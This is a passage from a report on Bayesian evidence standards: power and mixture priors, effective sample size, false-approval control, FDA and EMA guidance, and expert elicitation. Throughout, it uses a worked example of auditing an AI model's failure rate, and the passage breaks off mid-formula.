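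Ratta and colleagues argue that the weight and the width of the cautious component should be chosen together. They suggest asking experts what new result would lead them to give even odds that the old data apply, then working back to the weight. Suppose a reviewer would give even odds after one failure in 300. With a flat cautious component, the starting weight on the old data would have to be about 4%, far below the seemingly cautious 50%. A clean audit would then raise the weight to 92% and give a bound of 0.18%. This procedure at least ties the weight to a result the reviewer can imagine, though the reviewer's answer is still a judgement.

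Making the cautious component vaguer doesn't help. Analysts sometimes represent ignorance by a beta distribution with both parameters close to zero, because it hardly shifts the estimate when the data contain both successes and failures. Viele points out that it behaves very differently when every result is the same. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its probability at the two extremes, so under this prior a model is almost certain either to fail always or to fail never. One clean test nearly rules out the first possibility. Five clean tests, with no borrowing, would give a 95% probability that the failure probability is below 0.1%. A reviewer should therefore check any prior labelled "non-informative" by calculating what it implies after a handful of clean tests.

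### Other ways to discount

An analyst who cannot choose a power for the power prior might estimate it from the data. The normalized power prior does this by treating the power as another unknown with its own prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this method discounts the old data even when the new data match them perfectly. *ANPP* (2024) reports that, with enough data, any real difference between the two datasets, however small, drives the estimated power towards zero.

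Suppose the analyst in the running example starts with no preference among powers between 0 and 1, which makes the average power 0.50. A clean audit raises the average only to 0.56, and the upper bound is about 0.22%. This bound looks suitably cautious mainly because the analyst started with no preference among powers. The audit adds very little of that caution, and a different starting assumption would give a different bound.

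Treating the weight in a mixture as unknown changes even less. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) showed in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* that a distribution of possible weights leads to the same conclusions about the quantity of interest as a fixed weight equal to the average of that distribution, so someone still has to choose the average.

FDA's draft briefly covers two further dynamic methods. Commensurate priors tie the amount of borrowing to the similarity between old and new results, and the analyst controls how fast it declines as they diverge. Elastic priors work in two steps: the analyst first calculates a score for how well the two sets of data agree, then uses a chosen function to convert this score into a degree of borrowing between 0 and 1. FDA finds elastic priors very flexible but notes that this can make a particular function hard to justify. (Hierarchical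 models, which estimate how much studies differ from one another, are another option.)

Viele raises another problem with methods that set the weight directly from the observed disagreement between the old and new data. A trial could narrowly miss its success criterion when slightly worse results would have met it, because those results would have agreed better with the old data and so given those data more weight. He has not seen this with other methods.

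None of these methods solves the problem of clean audits. When neither the old nor the new results include a failure, they appear to agree perfectly, and the method borrows as much from the old results as the analyst's settings allow.

### Is the claim already proved before the audit?

The new data may not outweigh an overly optimistic prior, so reviewers need to examine the prior before the audit begins. In its 2010 device guidance, FDA recommends two checks.

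The first is to calculate the probability of the claim from the prior alone. FDA recommends that this probability not be "too high" and, in particular, that it be lower than the probability the company must reach at the end. Otherwise a favourable prior could hide unfavourable results from the new study.

At full weight, the 3,000 old tests alone give the claim a probability of 95.0%. This already meets the developer's 95% requirement without any new evidence, so the prior fails the check. With a power of 0.1, the prior probability is 26%, and the prior passes easily.

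The check is weak if reviewers apply it as a simple cut-off. A developer who counted 2,900 old tests instead of 3,000 would have a prior probability of 94.5%, just under the limit. A clean audit would then raise it to 95.9% and establish the claim. FDA decides case by case what counts as "too high", so a reviewer can also reject 94.5%.

The equal mixture of Beta(1, 3001) and the flat prior is harder to catch. Its prior probability of the claim is 48%, because the flat half contributes almost nothing, so it passes comfortably. Yet after a clean audit it gives practically the same bound as full weight. The 300 tests raise the probability from 48% to 96% mainly by ruling out the very high failure rates to which the flat prior gave so much weight, so the increase does not reflect the strength of the tests alone.

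### Do borrowed tests outnumber new ones?

The second check in FDA's 2010 guidance compares the amount of borrowed information with the amount of new information. FDA warns that if a company borrows more patients than it enrols, the prior may be too informative and may need to be changed. At full weight, the developer borrows 3,000 old tests and runs 300 new ones, a ratio of ten to one.

Weru and colleagues recommend a similar limit when old data might dominate. The analyst can widen the informative component until it carries no more information than the new data. The developer would then count at most 300 of the old tests, which corresponds to a power of 0.1 and a bound of 0.50%.

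Under this limit, matching each new test with one borrowed test can at best halve the bound from a clean audit, because that bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. To reach a bound of 0.1%, the developer would need about 1,500 new clean tests and 1,500 borrowed ones. That would save half the testing, but the audit would still have to be five times its present size.

Applying the check to a discounted prior requires its effective sample size, which is the number of tests the prior is worth. Ji describes the usual method for a beta prior, which is to add its two parameters. By this method, Beta(1, 301), the prior with a power of 0.1, is worth 302 tests, of which 300 are borrowed and two come from the flat prior.

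FDA's 2010 guidance uses a different formula, based on how much the borrowed data narrow the posterior:

effective sample size = n × V₁/V₂.

Here n is the number of new tests, V₁ is the posterior variance without borrowing, and V₂ is the posterior variance with borrowing. Subtracting n leaves the number of borrowed tests. The formula works well for ordinary averages, where doubling the data halves the variance.

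The formula overcounts borrowed tests when there are no failures. With a power of 0.1, the developer adds 300 clean tests to the 300 in the audit. The audit alone gives a Beta(1, 301) posterior, with a variance of about 0.0000109. Adding the developer's tests changes it to Beta(1, 601), with a variance of about 0.00000275. The ratio of the two variances is 3.96, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,188 and counts 888 borrowed tests instead of 300.

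This happens because doubling the number of clean tests also halves the estimated failure probability. The mean and standard deviation of a Beta(1, m) distribution are both roughly 1/m, so the variance is roughly 1/m². Twice as many clean tests therefore reduce the variance to about a quarter, which in the formula amounts to four times as much data. At full weight, the formula gives more than 35,000 borrowed tests, although the developer has only 3,000.

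Viele warns that most definitions of effective sample size are rules of thumb, which can produce negative numbers or numbers larger than the borrowed sample. For a clean audit, a more useful measure is the number of extra clean tests that would have produced the same bound. The next table compares the two counts. Each mixture gives half its weight to the old tests.

| Prior | Probability of the claim before the audit | Upper bound after a clean audit | Extra clean tests giving the same bound | Borrowed tests by the variance formula |
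|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests at full weight | 95.0% | 0.091% | 3,000 | about 35,300 |
| Power of 0.1 | 26% | 0.50% | 300 | 888 |
| Old tests ignored | 0.1% | 0.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with Beta(1, 1) | 48% | 0.092% | about 2,940 | about 19,600 |
| Mixture with Beta(1, 99) | 52% | 0.36% | about 520 | about 1,170 |

Both counts show that the mixture with the flat prior relies too heavily on prior evidence, even though it passed the first check. Its bound is as tight as if the developer had added about 2,940 clean tests to the audit. The variance formula errs on the side of rejecting priors here, since a reviewer using it would object once the developer borrowed more than about 125 clean tests. A developer could fairly complain about that, and a reviewer should probably use the count based on the bound.

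How much a mixture borrows also depends on the result. In its 2026 draft, FDA therefore asks companies to report the effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes, including its average and maximum, and to recalculate it after the trial. For the mixture with the flat prior, the effective sample size for a clean audit matters most, because a clean audit is the result the developer hopes for and leads to the most borrowing.

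### How much do the assumptions have to change?

A prior can pass both checks and still depend on a weight that someone chose. FDA therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors and sees whether the conclusion changes. The company should plan these alternatives before the trial and report the results for different amounts of borrowing. If the claim holds under all of these priors, reviewers don't need to agree on a single weight.

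A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest weight on prior evidence that still supports the claim. Weru and colleagues describe how researchers used it to extend evidence about a treatment from adults to adolescents. They looked for the lowest weight on the adult data at which the treatment showed a benefit in adolescents, then considered whether the two groups were similar enough to justify that weight. This is easier for experts than choosing a weight from scratch, because they only have to judge whether the required weight is too high.

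The tipping point for the developer's claim of 0.1% depends heavily on the method. With a power prior, each old test must count for at least 0.90 of a new test. With a mixture that uses Beta(1, 99) as its cautious component, the developer must be at least 93% sure at the outset that the old tests apply. Few reviewers would accept either figure when the old tests were run on different models.

With the flat prior as the cautious component, the tipping point is only 16%. Someone who gave the old tests just a one-in-six chance of applying would still conclude after a clean audit that the claim had a 95% probability of being true. If the sensitivity analysis varied only the weight, the developer could report that the claim held for every weight from 16% to 100%, which would look very robust. The analysis has to vary the cautious component too, and a reviewer should ask for at least one version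 in which that component describes a fix that only partly worked.

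## Must a Bayesian test still limit false approvals?

A sensitivity analysis holds the audit's result fixed and varies the prior. Regulators also want analysts to assume that a product is unacceptable and calculate the chance that it would pass anyway. This chance is the false approval rate, or type I error rate. Power is the chance that an acceptable product passes. Statisticians call both figures operating characteristics because they describe how a decision rule performs over many uses.

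Conventional drug trials almost always hold the false approval rate to 2.5%. Statisticians and regulators disagree about whether a trial that borrows earlier evidence should have to meet the same limit.

### How simulation reveals a test's error rates

In its 2010 device guidance, FDA usually recommends simulating a Bayesian trial before it starts. The analyst assumes a true value for the quantity being measured, such as a failure probability of 0.1%. A computer then simulates thousands of trials of a product with that value, and the analyst applies the planned decision rule, including the prior, to each one. The share of simulated trials that end in approval estimates the product's chance of approval.

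If the chosen value is the borderline at which the product should just fail, this share is the highest false approval rate the rule allows. If the value is good enough to deserve approval, the share is the rule's power. FDA wants the simulations to copy the real plan, including any early looks at the data and changes the company might make partway through.

Suppose that whenever the AI audit finds no failures, a reviewer accepts the developer's claim that the failure probability is below 0.1%. This audit is simple enough that we can calculate the chance of passing directly. The table shows that chance for three audit sizes.

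| True failure probability | Is the claim true? | 300 tests | 1,500 tests | 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Yes | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.05% | Yes | 86% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.1% | No (borderline) | 74% | 22% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | No | 55% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | No | 4.9% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Small changes to a rule can greatly alter these figures. If an audit requires 300 tests without a failure, a model that fails in 1% of cases passes 4.9% of the time. Allowing the developer to repeat a failed audit once raises that to 9.6%. When a plan combines several such features, simulation is necessary.

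### No prior can rescue a small audit

The prior affects only how the reviewer interprets a clean audit, so it cannot lower the 74% chance that a borderline model passes the audit of 300 tests.

A clean audit is also the best result the developer can get. If the prior is too weak for a clean audit to earn approval, no model can pass and the false approval rate is zero. Otherwise, the rate is at least 74%. A reviewer could get a rate between these only by approving clean audits at random. Approving about one in 15 would hold the rate to 5%, but then even a model that never fails would pass less than 7% of the time.

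This lottery is absurd, but no other test with 300 scenarios and a 5% limit on false approvals gives an acceptable product a better chance of passing, however good the product is. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful.

Annette Kopp-Schneider, a biostatistician at the German Cancer Research Center, and colleagues proved in 2020 that the difficulty is general. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) summarises their theorem as showing that, where a uniformly most powerful test exists, borrowing cannot increase power without also raising the maximum false approval rate. This holds even if the analyst discounts old data that conflict with the new.

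The old data are fixed before the new trial begins, as *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains. Any method of borrowing from them therefore amounts to a rule for which new results will lead to approval. That rule is itself a test of the new data alone, so it cannot have more power than the most powerful test with the same false approval rate.

Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, propose a fair way to judge what a test gains by borrowing prior evidence. The analyst calculates the false approval rate of the test that borrows, sets a test that doesn't borrow to the same rate, and then compares their power.

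In the running example, a reviewer who gives all 3,000 old tests full weight and requires a probability of 95% approves after a clean audit and refuses after a single failure. A reviewer who ignored the old tests would make the same decisions by lowering the required probability to 26%. The old tests may be a good reason to accept the lower standard, but they do not make the audit better at telling good models from bad ones.

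The theorem has an exception for basket trials, in which researchers test one drug in several diseases at once. The results they might borrow are then not yet fixed, and no single test is best in every situation. An AI developer could similarly audit ten models together, with 300 scenarios each, and release them only if all 3,000 tests are clean. If every model fails in 0.1% of cases, the group passes just under 5% of the time. But if nine of the models never fail and the tenth fails in 0.1% of cases, the group passes 74% of the time. The error rate is therefore low only if the models are bad together. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* likewise cautions that most borrowing methods are not designed to control false approvals.

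### What FDA asked for in 2010

FDA acknowledged in 2010 that a purely Bayesian approach does not necessarily put as much emphasis on type I error, here a false approval, as frequentist methods do. It still asked device makers to report the chances of approving a bad device and of rejecting a good one, and said it would "strive for reasonable control" of false approvals.

FDA may accept a higher false approval rate when earlier evidence is favourable, because the new trial may not need to provide as much information. How much higher depends mainly on FDA's confidence in the earlier evidence. FDA is more willing to accept an increase that comes from a large amount of valid prior data than one from a poor choice of studies. It also considers how serious a false approval would be.

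If the rate is still too high, the remedies in the guidance include requiring a higher posterior probability, discounting the old data, enrolling more patients and looking at the results less often before the trial ends. For the AI audit, only a larger sample would be useful. A clean audit with full borrowing gives the claim a probability of 96.3%, so no model could pass if the requirement were raised to 97%. Discounting is also all-or-nothing, because no model could pass once each old test counted for less than about 0.90 of a new one.

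FDA's other remedies change how the company calculates the error rate. One is to calculate it at a point some distance from the borderline, and FDA leaves the choice of point to clinical judgement. At a true failure probability of 1%, the audit of 300 tests has a false approval rate of 4.9%, so it would meet a 5% limit without any new tests. But a model that failed in, say, 0.5% of cases would still pass 22% of the time, so whether the choice of 1% is reasonable depends on how much harm such a model would do.

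Another is to average the false approval rate over all the unacceptable failure rates, weighted by a prior. This average depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst uses the 3,000 old tests as the prior, the unacceptable models are mostly just over the limit and the average is 67%. With Beta(1, 99), which expects a failure rate of about 1%, it falls to 18%. With the flat prior it is only 0.25%, because most of the unacceptable failure rates are then so high that any audit would catch them. A reviewer should therefore be wary of an average error rate based on a vague prior.

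### Two ways to set the standard in 2026

In its 2026 draft guidance for drugs, FDA describes two main ways to decide what posterior probability a company must reach. One is to calibrate the requirement to the type I error rate, which means adjusting it until simulations show few enough false approvals. FDA considers this suitable when a company uses Bayesian methods to run a complicated trial and its prior contains little or no outside information.

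The other way is to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the probability that a drug works is 98%, the probability that it does not is 2%, and FDA and the company decide whether that is small enough in the circumstances. FDA considers this appropriate for trials that borrow evidence, but only if the prior accurately and comprehensively reflects that evidence. The company also needs FDA's agreement not to calibrate the error rate.

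The draft also advises against using an increase in the type I error rate to measure how much a trial has borrowed. FDA finds it inconsistent to adopt a prior that a drug has some effect and then judge that prior by assuming the drug has none. It adds that dynamic methods borrow less when the new results look poor, which limits the increase in false approvals.

Neither argument applies well to the AI audit. The developer's prior allows a 5% probability that the new model is over the limit, so asking what would happen if it were is consistent with that prior. Dynamic discounting also gives little protection when an audit is clean.

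In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed FDA's decision to stop insisting on type I error control when priors are informative, and called it a major break from the past. But FDA's device centre has not adopted the draft, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Although the centre has used Bayesian methods for longer, some recent experience suggests that it prefers designs that a company can also justify by their type I error rate.

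### How many approved systems would be good?

A false approval rate of 5% means that a bad system has a 5% chance of passing, not that 5% of approved systems are bad. A regulator who has just seen a system pass wants to know the chance that it is bad, which also depends on how many of the submitted systems are bad.

For trials that are not calibrated to type I error, FDA suggests reporting the probability of a correct decision, meaning the share of approved products that deserve approval. The analyst needs two priors to calculate it. The company will use the analysis prior to interpret the real results. The design prior describes the range of products that could plausibly enter the trial, and the simulation draws its true values from this prior. FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

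Suppose half of the models that developers submit fail in 0.01% of cases and the other half in 1%. The good models pass an audit of 300 tests 97% of the time and the bad ones 4.9% of the time. About 95% of the models that pass are therefore good:

0.5 × 0.970 / (0.5 × 0.970 + 0.5 × 0.049) = 0.95.

If only one submitted model in ten is good, the figure drops to 69%. Almost a third of the approved models are then bad, even though the audit's false approval rate for bad models is still 4.9%.

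The result also depends on how often the bad models fail. The next table repeats the calculation for bad models that fail in 0.2% of cases, twice the limit, and compares the small audit with one large enough for strict error control.

| Share of submitted models that are good | Failure rate of the bad models | Good models among those passing 300 tests | Good models among those passing 2,995 tests |
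|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 1% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 0.2% | 64% | 99.7% |
| One in ten | 0.2% | 16% | 97% |

Under the most pessimistic of these assumptions, five out of six models that pass the small audit are bad. The large audit does well in every row. The FDA suggests using such comparisons to show that wrong decisions are very unlikely even if the design and analysis priors disagree. The small audit, with its 300 tests, could not meet that standard.

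FDA also recommends reporting Bayesian power, which is the chance of success averaged over a prior. In the two scenarios where bad models fail in 1% of cases, Bayesian power is 51% and 14%. A low figure can mean that most candidates are bad, so it does not necessarily indicate a fault in the audit.

### The case for and against strict control

The statistician Frank Harrell is among the strongest opponents of judging Bayesian trials by their type I error rate. Ji reports his argument that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the results, and that tying this probability to long-run error rates creates confusion. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), published on Harrell's website, describes the draft as a welcome first, since FDA had not put forward purely Bayesian operating characteristics before. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026),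 a post on Gelman's blog, notes that calibration to type I error is listed first among the approaches and comments that this "does not sound encouraging!"

Gelman and colleagues argue more narrowly that there is no compelling reason to abandon error control when the prior carries little information, since the Bayesian analysis then works much like a conventional one. Substantial earlier evidence, however, may already contradict the assumption that a treatment has no effect, so an error rate calculated from that assumption means less. They recognise that a company could build optimistic assumptions into a favourable prior, so they would require a clearly stated prior and make sure reviewers can see how much it affects the result.

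Supporters of strict control think this safeguard leaves too much to the reviewer's judgement. The false approval rate at a given failure probability is the same whoever calculates it, and a company cannot lower it by finding more favourable evidence. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* questions whether borrowing historical data to gain power can be scientifically justified, given that it always increases false approvals.

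Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*. Their method lets false approvals rise when a trial borrows results for its comparison group, and ties the permitted rise to how far the new results conflict with the old ones. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the method has the same weakness as dynamic discounting when an audit is clean.

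The diabetes trial of empagliflozin and linagliptin in children shows that this choice can change the conclusion about a drug. The main, conventional analysis found a significant benefit for empagliflozin but not for linagliptin. With borrowed evidence, the probability that linagliptin was better than a placebo was 98.2%, according to the European Medicines Agency's report of a June 2025 meeting, *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). That is above the 97.5% that FDA required for REBYOTA. A reader who insists on error control would still consider linagliptin unproven, even though the chance that it does not work is less than 2% if the prior is trusted.

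Drug companies have asked FDA to clarify which standard applies. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the public comments on the draft. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, agreed that companies need not always calibrate to type I error but wanted FDA to specify when it expects calibration and when calibration is optional. The group suggested treating small patient populations separately and distinguishing borrowed evidence about a treatment's effect from borrowed evidence about background quantities.

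The drugmaker EMD Serono raised the problem of early looks at the data and suggested that a company whose trial is not calibrated should state in advance how often it expects to look. An AI developer who stops testing at a convenient moment creates a similar problem, so its audit plan should specify when testing may stop.

### Europe has not decided

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has been more cautious than FDA. According to its workshop report, which does not represent EMA's official position, current practice relies mainly on conventional methods with strict type I error control. Workshop participants discussed a case in which FDA accepted a Bayesian result and EMA did not.

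They also heard about a rejected proposal to borrow survival data between trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trials ran in parallel and had overlapping comparison groups, which would seem to favour borrowing. Regulators refused to accept borrowing as the main analysis because the patients might differ in uncontrolled ways, their later treatments could affect survival, and borrowing would make false positives more likely.

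Kopp-Schneider presented her theorem at the same meeting. In her account, borrowing can still bring real benefits if regulators accept that the old and new data are similar, but they then have to rely on that assumption and give up strict error control. Another speaker, Nicky Best, noted that calibrating to a strict limit often removes the gain in power and proposed averaging the error rate over plausible values instead.

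In January 2026, EMA began consulting on what its own guidance should cover. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) leaves open what to do when a trial that borrows evidence cannot control type I error, and which other error measures might be acceptable. In slides EMA published about the project, the speaker also asked how to ensure that different statistical approaches test a drug equally severely. EMA plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

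ICH E20, a draft international guideline on adaptive trials, may influence the answer. Bretz, Rantell and Koch list its principles in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, and one is to limit the chance of wrong conclusions. The principles apply to both conventional and Bayesian methods. People could still disagree about whether a Bayesian test must limit the rate of false approvals, because a Bayesian can limit wrong conclusions by requiring a high posterior probability instead.

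### When a false approval could cause severe harm

Bayesian decision theory has its own way of taking severe harm into account. The analyst assigns a cost, or loss, to each possible mistake and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. If a false approval is L times as bad as rejecting a good system, the reviewer should approve only when the probability that the system is acceptable exceeds

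L / (L + 1).

A requirement of 95% therefore treats a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. The requirement rises to 99% if a false approval is 99 times as bad, and to 99.9% if it is 999 times as bad. In 2010, FDA similarly suggested that 90%, 95% or even 99% could be a reasonable degree of certainty where a device might cause death or serious disability. In its 2026 draft, FDA allows companies to base their success criteria on expected loss, and says the calculation can include how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

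A stricter requirement means more testing for the AI developer. Starting from a flat prior, reaching a probability of 99% takes about 4,600 clean tests, and reaching 99.9% takes about 6,900. If all 3,000 old tests count in full, the developer still needs about 1,600 new ones for 99% or 3,900 for 99.9%. But a developer with 7,000 old tests could meet even the stricter requirement before the audit began, so raising the required probability offers little protection if the prior is wrong.

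The case for limiting false approvals is stronger when a failure could cause severe harm. A small audit cannot reveal that the prior was too optimistic, and the developer usually knows more than the reviewer about how the earlier evidence came about. In medicine, a strict limit may delay a useful treatment for patients who have no alternative. Delaying an AI model's release by a few weeks for more tests will rarely do comparable harm.

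Still, requiring strict control at exactly 0.1% makes the earlier evidence irrelevant to the decision. A reviewer who wants that control should ask for 2,995 clean tests. A reasonable compromise is to choose an intolerable failure probability, limit false approvals at that level whatever the prior, and let earlier evidence support the rest of the claim.

If the intolerable level is 1%, the audit of 300 tests is already large enough to keep false approvals to 5%. If it is 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 clean tests, and could then reach the claim of 0.1% by counting each of the 3,000 old tests as half a new one. The intolerable level should be closer to the claim itself when the harm is worse, which leaves less for the prior to contribute.

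This approach does not work for the most extreme harms, because no developer can run the trillions of tests needed to control false approvals at the limits that Buhl and colleagues consider for events killing 1,000 or more people. Even with a high posterior probability, a reviewer would have to refuse approval or rely on evidence whose error rate nobody can measure.

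## Can expert judgement serve as a prior, and who must agree to it?

A Bayesian audit needs numbers that no test can supply, such as how much weight to give the 3,000 old tests or what failure rate to expect if the fix only partly worked. Experts are the obvious people to ask for these numbers, and where no earlier tests exist, they may have to provide the whole prior. Statisticians use "elicitation" to mean a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities.

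### FDA's position on expert opinion

In 2010, FDA told device makers that priors based on clinical data usually cause less controversy than priors based mainly on personal opinion. It also warned that if its outside advisers or other clinical evaluators disagree with the opinions behind a prior, the dispute could delay or jeopardize approval.

FDA's 2026 draft describes a narrower use for experts. A company may run a formal elicitation to help decide how much to borrow from earlier trials. The experts judge how far the earlier results apply to the new patients, but the results still come from data. FDA wants the company to consult it first about the scope and usefulness of the exercise, and to specify the procedure in advance. Otherwise the company could see the experts' answers before choosing how to combine them, and pick the method that suited it.

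The AI developer could similarly ask experts for the probability that the old tests apply to the new model. This is easier to estimate than how often the model fails, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. If the cautious alternative is a failure rate of around 1%, the experts must be at least 93% sure that the old tests apply before a clean audit can support the developer's claim.

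### How an elicitation works

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is one of the best-known protocols. The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed it for small groups of experts who meet with a trained facilitator. Suppose an AI company uses it to obtain a prior for the new model's failure probability.

The facilitator first defines the quantity precisely enough that every expert judges the same thing. "In what share of real coding sessions will the model conceal a mistake from the user?" might be precise enough, while "How safe is the model?" is too vague. The organisers send every expert the same evidence dossier, and the experts practise on an unrelated question.

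Each expert then works alone. They write down the lowest and highest values they find plausible, then a median, which is the value they think the truth is equally likely to lie above or below. Starting with the extremes helps stop people from staying too close to a favourite value. They then divide each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles.

The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions together. The experts discuss why they differ, and one of them may know about a test the others missed. They then look for a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might reasonably hold after listening to the whole discussion, even if no expert would have chosen it alone. They don't settle their differences by voting or taking an average.

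Finally, the facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answers and tells the experts what it implies, which can surprise them when failures are rare. Suppose the group thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be above or below 0.05%, and has a 75% chance of being below 0.1%. These answers fit Beta(1, 1386), so two fairly modest judgements count as much as about 1,385 clean tests, more than four times the audit's 300. If all 300 audit tests were clean, the upper bound would be 0.18% instead of 0.99%.

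Even this would not establish the claim of 0.1%. A prior of the same shape would have to be worth about 2,700 clean tests to do that, so the experts would have to be 93% sure of the claim before the audit. The audit would then raise their confidence by less than two percentage points.

Elicitation can also be much simpler. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) described a questionnaire for a trial of intensive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Nine clinicians considered how much the treatment might change the share of patients alive and free of disease after two years. Each spread 100% of their belief over the possible changes, in steps of five percentage points. Two of the nine gave answers that did not overlap.

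The statisticians averaged the nine percentages in each interval. The resulting prior had a median improvement of 11 percentage points and gave an 8% chance that the treatment made things worse. Another common method, the geometric average, multiplies the experts' percentages together. It would have failed here because, in every interval, at least one of the two clinicians who disagreed completely had put 0%, so every product would have been zero.

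### How good are experts' judgements?

The same paper includes a pelvic cancer trial of neutron therapy, a form of radiotherapy, in which the experts turned out to be too optimistic. Ten clinicians and physicists who knew about the therapy gave their opinions in March 1988, before seeing any results from the trial. On average, they saw a 28% chance that neutrons were worse than conventional radiotherapy and a 26% chance that neutrons were good enough to recommend as routine treatment. In earlier randomised trials, which had used different doses, patients did considerably better on conventional treatment.

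By the interim analysis, 59 patients had died. The death rate with conventional treatment was about two-thirds of the rate with neutrons, a result close to that of the earlier trials. Even with the experts' prior, the probability that neutrons were worse rose from 28% to 79%, and the probability of a worthwhile benefit fell to 0.4%. The principal investigator stopped recruiting patients.

In another case, researchers relied on data and did better. Before a trial of the heart drug propranolol, they used five European trials of similar drugs to predict that it would cut deaths by 28%, which is what the trial found. The prediction had a standard error of about ten percentage points, so such a close match was partly luck.

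Deaths were common in the neutron trial, so its data could correct the experts' judgement. An audit that finds no failures can't correct an optimistic panel in this way. A model that fails twice as often as the claim allows will often pass, and the panel would then become more confident.

Two trials are weak evidence about experts in general. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a protocol, called the classical model, that measures how accurate experts are. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts get more weight in the combined answer if their ranges are reasonably narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should.

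Experts in many fields tend to be overconfident. The ranges they give are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than it should. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of Bayesian methods for evaluating health treatments, warns that subjective priors tend to be biased in predictable ways.

Poor calibration of this kind could undermine the AI developer's claim. Suppose experts are right only 70% of the time when they say they are 93% sure. If the developer used a prior of the same shape that gave the claim a 70% chance, a clean audit would raise this to only 78%.

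AI developers could test their experts more easily than most other industries can. They could ask for predictions about older models that the experts have not studied, then compare the predictions with test results. This would work only for failures common enough to measure. An expert who can tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 10% may still be poor at telling 0.1% from 0.5%.

### The dispute over subjective priors

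Some critics doubt that careful elicitation is enough, because a whole profession can be wrong in the same direction. In *Bayesians in clinical trials*, Moyé (2007) thought Bayesian methods had much to offer but counted widespread prior "disinformation" in clinical medicine among the obstacles to using them.

Experts can share a mistaken belief. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed the drugs prevented sudden death. In a large American trial of two of these drugs, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. A panel of those doctors would have produced a prior that strongly favoured the treatment, and their agreement would have made the prior look well founded.

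Other critics are more concerned about who chooses the prior. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026) discusses a commentary on FDA's draft in which Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and two colleagues warned that trials could lose objectivity if they used priors specific to a company or an investigator. Teira, in *Frequentist versus Bayesian Clinical Trials*, considers impartiality the main virtue of conventional trials for a regulator. These trials assign patients to the drug at random and follow fixed rules for interpreting the results. Teira acknowledges their serious statistical and ethical flaws, but would still put impartiality first.

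Defenders reply that nobody can avoid judgement. In *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making*, Brownstein, Louis and colleagues (2019), who include both Bayesian and conventional statisticians, point out that conventional analysts also use judgement when they choose a model or a test. They prefer the word "judgement" to "opinion" because an opinion may rest only on preference, whereas a judgement should be informed, carefully considered and transparent.

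*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* gives two further replies to the charge of subjectivity. In many analyses, a wide range of sensible priors leads to similar results. When the results differ, stating the subjective choices as a prior at least makes them visible. These replies have not persuaded everyone, and the charge has deterred national statistics agencies from using Bayesian methods.

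Depending on the prior, the same clean audit can give an upper bound anywhere from 0.09% to 0.99%, so the claim that sensible priors usually agree does not help the AI developer. A stronger argument for an explicit prior is that a reviewer can dispute a stated weight much more easily than an unstated assumption.

A company that chooses its own prior still has a conflict of interest, even if the prior is visible. A reader of Gelman's post asked why a regulator would let a drug company choose the prior, and suggested that the regulator's staff should tell the company which one to use. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model and the size of effect they assume when planning a trial. He would let them choose the prior too, if they justify it and someone checks the justification.

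The comparison with effect sizes is not quite fair, because a company has more reason to exaggerate a prior. An overly optimistic prior increases its chance of success, whereas assuming too large an effect leads it to plan too small a trial, which reduces that chance.

### What would convince a sceptic?

Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed analysing a trial under a "community of priors" that covers a range of reasonable views, so that not everyone has to accept the same prior. One prior represents a sceptic, who doubts that the treatment has a large effect, and another represents an enthusiast, who expects it to work about as well as the trial's designers hope. Before stopping a trial early because the treatment seems to work, the organisers should check whether the results would convince the sceptic. If they are stopping because it seems not to work, they should check whether the results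 would convince the enthusiast. They suggest that sceptical priors may be particularly appropriate for regulators.

The sceptical prior can come from the trial's own design. The sceptic's best guess is that the treatment makes no difference, and the sceptic allows only a small probability, γ, that the benefit exceeds what the designers hoped for. If the trial will have n patients, this prior is worth n₀ patients, where

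n₀ / n = (z_γ / (z_α + z_β))².

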